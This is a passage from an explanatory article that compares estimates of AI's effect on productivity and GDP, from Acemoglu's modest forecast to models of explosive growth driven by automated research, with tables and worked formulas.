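Allowing for light use, Korinek and colleagues assume that people did about 10 percent of the affected work with AI in mid-2026, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Acemoglu expects AI to be profitable in 23 percent of exposed tasks by 2034, so adoption would be a little under halfway to his figure after two years. It would have to slow down soon to match his forecast.

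Combined, these readings give a rough estimate of what AI has already contributed. If AI affects 14 percent of work and people use it for a tenth of that, it is now used in 1.4 percent of the economy's work. With a labour share of 60 percent and the savings that Korinek and colleagues assume for 2026, TFP would be between 0.25 and 0.4 percent higher than without AI. That is already around half of Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.66 percent. The result is proportional to the assumed 10 percent, but if that figure is even roughly right, Acemoglu's estimate will probably turn out too low.

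### How much time AI saves

Acemoglu's estimate of 27 percent savings has held up better than his other inputs. Korinek and colleagues use recent field trials and studies of leading firms to put savings at about 26 to 36 percent of a task's cost in 2026. Goldman's 30 percent for two uses is within that range, and Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent is a little above it.

In November 2025, Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic published a much higher figure. They used people's conversations with Claude to estimate how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it, and found a log gain of 1.6, meaning that AI cut the time by about 80 percent. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal website that puts this estimate and Acemoglu's into one formula, attributes the whole difference between the two results to the gain per task.

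Conversations are a poor basis for a national average because people choose to bring Claude the jobs it does well. The conversations also end before users have checked the answer, fixed its mistakes or decided not to use it. Korinek and colleagues, who include McCrory, treat the 1.6 figure with caution. They assume gains of about a quarter of that for 2026, and even their extreme scenario reaches only half of it by 2030.

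The dispute over this input also matters less than it seems to. With an 80 percent saving and his other inputs unchanged, Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP gain of about 2 percent over ten years, or somewhat more after correcting for the formula's error with large savings. A boom would require AI to spread to far more of the economy's work.

According to Goldman's March tracker, AI saves workers at most about an hour a day, or an eighth of an eight-hour day. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will save 1.2 percent of all labour (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27). If one worker in ten saved the full hour and spent it on equally useful work, the economy would already have reached that figure. Few workers save that much, and nobody knows how much of the saved time turns into extra output.

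### The national figures

Syverson (2026) estimates that US labour productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s, and finds a similar pattern in TFP. Over four years the difference adds up to nearly 3 percent, or about 1.6 percent of TFP by the conversion used above for Goldman's forecast. If AI were responsible for two-fifths of the acceleration, it would already have raised TFP by about the 0.66 percent that Acemoglu forecast.

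AI probably isn't responsible for much of the recent acceleration in productivity growth. The acceleration began before ChatGPT existed, when investment in AI was still small, and it coincided with a surge in new businesses and job changes after the pandemic. Syverson concludes that AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration alone but may be contributing now. In their November paper for the Federal Reserve, Carollo and colleagues similarly judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and they attribute the recent pickup mostly to earlier causes.

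If AI were already important, productivity should have accelerated most in the sectors that use it most. Syverson compared sectors and found a positive link, but it was too weak to rule out chance. The main exception is retail, which uses little AI but had a large acceleration in productivity. Without retail the link is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit.

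The information sector, which includes software and media companies, does fit. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), the sector's labour productivity has grown much faster since generative AI appeared than it usually does, and much faster than productivity in the whole economy. The sector also has one of the highest rates of AI adoption. But it includes many of the companies that sell AI, so some of the growth may come from selling AI rather than using it.

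Low measured gains could also be misleading because of what Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm pays its staff $1 million to put up a building. Statisticians count the building as output. If the same staff instead spend the year redesigning the firm's procedures around AI, statisticians count their wages but not the new procedures, so measured productivity falls. Later, the procedures help produce goods but aren't counted as capital, so measured productivity rises more than it should. The three economists found that the first phase, when productivity is understated, could last well over a decade with earlier technologies.

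The hidden output is probably not large yet. Lichtenberg's article on Peng's note mentions an Atlanta Fed survey that implies about $280 billion of spending on AI-related reorganisation and similar investments in 2026, a little under 1 percent of US GDP. If official statistics missed all of it, true output would exceed measured output by that amount. This spending is preparation for AI, and it brings a gain later only if the new procedures work. The J-curve therefore explains how a gain could be delayed but doesn't guarantee one.

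Low measured gains could therefore reflect either a small effect or a delayed one, and for now even perfect statistics would do little to show which. Before mid-2026, GDP in the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues differs by no more than a few tenths of a percent, which is hard to separate from the effects of other causes of growth. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

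## The case for explosive growth and the replies to it

Acemoglu's formula estimates the economic gain from a fixed set of uses for AI. Even with Aghion and Bunel's larger inputs, it gives a one-time gain spread over ten years. Economists who take explosive growth seriously object to the structure of the calculation. In their models, AI helps the economy produce more and better AI, so growth keeps speeding up.

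Acemoglu left out improvements to machines in tasks that are already automated because he expects generative AI to affect other tasks. That is reasonable for chatbots, but the transformer, the kind of neural network behind them, also helps to steer cars, train robots and detect card fraud. Improvements to existing machines have mattered a great deal in the past. Electricity and machine tools raised productivity in factories that steam engines had already mechanised, during one of the fastest periods of growth in US history.

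Acemoglu's position on new tasks is harder to defend. He leaves out useful new tasks because he doubts that the industry is trying to create them, which is a judgement about companies' plans and not a result of his model.

The most serious omission from the estimate is science, where Acemoglu expects no large advances within ten years. If AI speeds up research, the discoveries will include better AI, so the first gain may be a poor guide to the total. He also assumed that AI's abilities would stay at roughly their 2023 level for a decade. A list of jobs exposed to AI drawn up in 2018 would probably have left out graphic design and creative writing, which were near the top of such lists a few years later.

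These objections don't establish that the true figure is much higher than 0.66 percent. For that, the critics need a mechanism.

### Workers that firms can build

A country can build a factory in a year or two, but it needs about two decades to raise and train a worker. In standard models this limits growth. If capital's share is 0.4 and a firm doubles its machines without hiring anyone, its output rises by only about 32 percent, because each machine has fewer people to run it. To raise output by another 32 percent, the firm would have to add twice as many machines as it did the first time.

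An AI system that could do a worker's whole job would remove this limit. Firms could buy more computing power and run more copies, so the workforce would grow with investment, as machinery does. Doubling the workforce and machinery would double output, and some of the extra output would be reinvested in expanding both again. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of the research group Epoch AI, add that a larger workforce brings increasing returns to scale, so that doubling the inputs more than doubles output. They also expect a jump in output if firms automate many tasks within a short time. After considering nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, they conclude that growth ten times as fast as today's is plausible.

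How fast such an economy would grow depends on how much its capital can produce. If machines and AI did all the work,

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Suppose firms invest a fifth of output, each dollar of capital produces 40 cents a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out annually, all fairly ordinary values. Growth is only 3 percent. To reach 30 percent with the same investment, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year. Replacing every worker is therefore not enough by itself to bring 30 percent growth. AI workers must also be very cheap for what they produce, or firms must invest much more.

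Epoch AI's GATE model accounts for AI becoming cheaper, and its AI workforce grows through more chips, better chips and better algorithms. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. The model's elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, slightly above Acemoglu's 0.5, but growth usually still accelerated at much lower values.

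Potlogea and Ho then made the model less favourable to growth by assuming that AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, that investors were unsure how much work AI would ever be able to do, and that displaced workers could not move to other tasks. When AI could do 40 percent of tasks, world output in the model still grew by 12 percent a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their 20th-century peaks.

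Potlogea and Ho rightly give no weight to the model's near-term path. With its standard settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which they call "extremely unlikely". The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, around a quarter of its output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, which was considered enormous, involved commitments of $500 billion. The model's figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their jobs even a little sooner would justify huge spending.

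Accounting for investors' uncertainty and the value that developers don't capture lowers the best level of investment in GATE only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why actual investment is so much lower, and they take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is also evidence against the model, since investors may know about obstacles that it leaves out, such as the difficulty of automating physical work. Without the investment that the model calls for, the growth it predicts wouldn't happen.

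Potlogea and Ho acknowledge these gaps, and point out that GATE also leaves out ordinary TFP growth, and that including it would raise the forecasts. They think people who are almost certain either way about explosive growth are overconfident.

### Hulten's theorem when savings are large

Explosive growth would involve changes far too large for the approximation in Hulten's theorem. One example is an economy in which labour is the only input, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and AI makes tasks that initially account for half of all spending ten times cheaper.

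Acemoglu's version of the formula multiplies the share by the percentage saving, giving 0.5 × 90, or 45 percent. This is far too low because a 90 percent fall in cost is a tenfold rise in productivity. Economists often use logarithms for changes of this size, and the theorem then gives a 3.2-fold gain (10^0.5). This is too high because it assumes that people keep spending half their money on tasks that have become very cheap.

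The exact answer comes from the average price of output. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is

P = (0.5 × √c₁ + 0.5 × √c₂)²

where c₁ is the new cost of the improved tasks and c₂ the cost of the others, both measured against a starting value of 1. If c₁ is 0.1 and c₂ is still 1, P is 0.43, and the same labour produces 1/0.43, or 2.3 times as much.

| Cost of the improved tasks | Output gain, log version of the theorem | Output gain, exact | Share of spending on the improved tasks afterwards |
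|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.2-fold | 2.3-fold | 24% |
| One hundredth | 10-fold | 3.3-fold | 9% |
| One thousandth | 32-fold | 3.8-fold | 3% |
| Free | Unlimited | 4-fold | 0% |

As the improved tasks get cheaper, people spend less on them, so each further improvement adds less to output. Even if those tasks became free, output would only quadruple. It would double if the workers who used to do them sat idle, and double again if those workers moved to the other half of the economy.

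A fourfold gain would still be far larger than Acemoglu's estimate. Spread over ten years, it would mean growth of 15 percent a year. Over five years, it would mean 32 percent a year, enough to count as explosive, but growth would then fall back. Keeping it that high would take a continually growing AI workforce, automation of almost every task, or research that keeps getting faster.

As long as people have to do some of the tasks, the same limit applies to the output that a growing AI workforce can add. The rapid growth in GATE at 30 percent automation can therefore last only if AI keeps taking over more tasks. The limit rises steeply as automation nears completion. If AI made 90 percent of the tasks in this economy free, output would rise a hundredfold.

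### Weak links

Economists call tasks weak links when a shortage of any one of them holds back total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix. He argues that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti quantify this argument. They use an elasticity of 0.3, so weak links matter more in their model than in Acemoglu's. They chose a low value because most studies find that firms can't easily substitute capital for labour. The history of computers also supports this choice. Computing power has become much cheaper and more abundant since 2000, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen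 from about 4.3 percent to 3 percent. Spending on the improved tasks falls in the table above for the same reason.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI could do all of software's current work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 1 percent, or by 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by just under 20 percent.

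That last figure understates the long-run gain because Jones and Tonetti hold labour and capital in the other tasks fixed. If the displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks as easily as in the one-factor economy above, the gain would be nearly 80 percent. That is much larger than 0.66 percent, but it is still a one-time gain.

Jones and Tonetti's study of US history gives some support to the critics who want to count improvements in machines. When a firm automates a task, the machine usually costs about as much as the worker it replaces, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. Acemoglu's formula counts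 one saving per task and leaves out the gains from later improvements in the machine.

For their historical estimates, Jones and Tonetti took the unusual step of asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in different years. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines and people in US business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

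Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth, letting AI automate research as well as production. In their March 2026 draft, automation at the historical pace of US business raises growth only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do. No real economy can have infinite income, but the result means nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating.

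Jones and Tonetti released the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November, after revising some of the numbers. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger who had heard Jones speak put the fastest case at 13 percent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that AI will automate work earlier than Jones assumes.

This disagreement is mostly about timing, since both sides expect very fast growth once machines can do nearly everything. The computer industry's record from 1987 to 2017 can't settle it, because that industry automated unusually fast by past standards but AI could be faster.

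### Five assumptions and a bet

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are already increasing explosively, and that a textbook growth model can turn this into explosive growth. They doubt that it will happen soon. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because it would require five things to hold at once:

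- Firms automate quickly in every part of the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

The second assumption fails in the one-factor economy above, where spending on the improved tasks falls from half the total to less than a quarter. In practice, spending might shift to messy jobs that AI can't finish, services that people want from other people, or scarce physical inputs. Growth would then depend increasingly on things that AI does little to improve.

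Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline and recommend thinking about future income before choosing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years, which most people would consider a big change. Growth of 16.6 percent a year multiplies income by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30.

Explosive growth may not require all five assumptions. GATE produces it without any growth in TFP. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, find that fully automating production could raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research might not. The assumptions also aren't independent, since AI that could take over research could probably take over a lot of other work. The first assumption looks like the hardest to meet by the mid-2030s, given that fewer than a fifth of US firms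 used AI in late 2025.

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms that he and Andrew Ho agreed in August with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its peak as of a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak means a rebound from a recession won't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

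MacAskill's side put up $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000. At those odds, betting on fast growth makes money on average if the probability of fast growth is above 20 percent. MacAskill can therefore take the bet even if he thinks he will probably lose, and Moll can take the other side even if he thinks fast growth is possible. The bet's threshold of 15 percent growth is half the rate usually called explosive.

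### Automated research

The last of the five assumptions concerns research, where economists get very different results from fairly similar models. In all three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, where AI's direct use in production raises GDP growth to 15 percent a year.

One reason is that research includes physical work, such as running experiments, which AI doesn't speed up in their model. The other is that ideas get harder to find as the easier ones run out, so a one-time increase in research raises the eventual level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Only a little of the benefit arrives within a few years.

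Korinek and colleagues say their result is probably a lower bound. Their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, in which new ideas lead to more automation, which then speeds up the search for ideas. The missing feedback may not matter much over a few years, but over a longer period it could matter more than anything the model includes.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this kind of feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the contrast comes from what each model includes. Davidson and colleagues describe two loops. In one, progress in one field of research helps the others, as when better chips let software researchers run more experiments. In the other, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing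 difficulty of finding ideas.

Jones and Tonetti's model gives a way to measure that strength. Suppose research spending rises by 1 percent and the resulting ideas eventually raise output by 0.95 percent. If research gets a fixed share of output, its funding rises by another 0.95 percent, then by 0.90 percent, and the effect gradually fades. If the first 1 percent raises output by 2 percent instead, each round is larger than the one before and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 for automation at the pace of US business as a whole and 2.06 at the pace of the computer industry. The threshold for explosive growth is 1, so the first case falls just short. Growth in that case approaches 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time.

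Davidson and colleagues find much faster growth. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of research in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. AI companies are already working towards automating software research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

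The weak-links reply is that the last few research tasks may be the slowest to automate. If people still have to decide which experiments to run, their decisions will limit the speed of research however quickly AI writes the code. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. So both sides can be right about their own models, and the disagreement is again about the speed of automation.

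In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought gives rough odds that AI progress would keep accelerating after AI had taken over AI research: 50 percent from better software alone, 65 percent from better chip technology alone, and 80 percent from higher chip production alone. The software feedback loop could run the fastest because it needs no new factories, but Forethought is least confident in it. These odds concern progress in AI, not growth in GDP. Even if AI improved extremely quickly, Moll and Imas would expect the economy to grow more slowly, because hospitals, building sites and government offices take time to change how they work.
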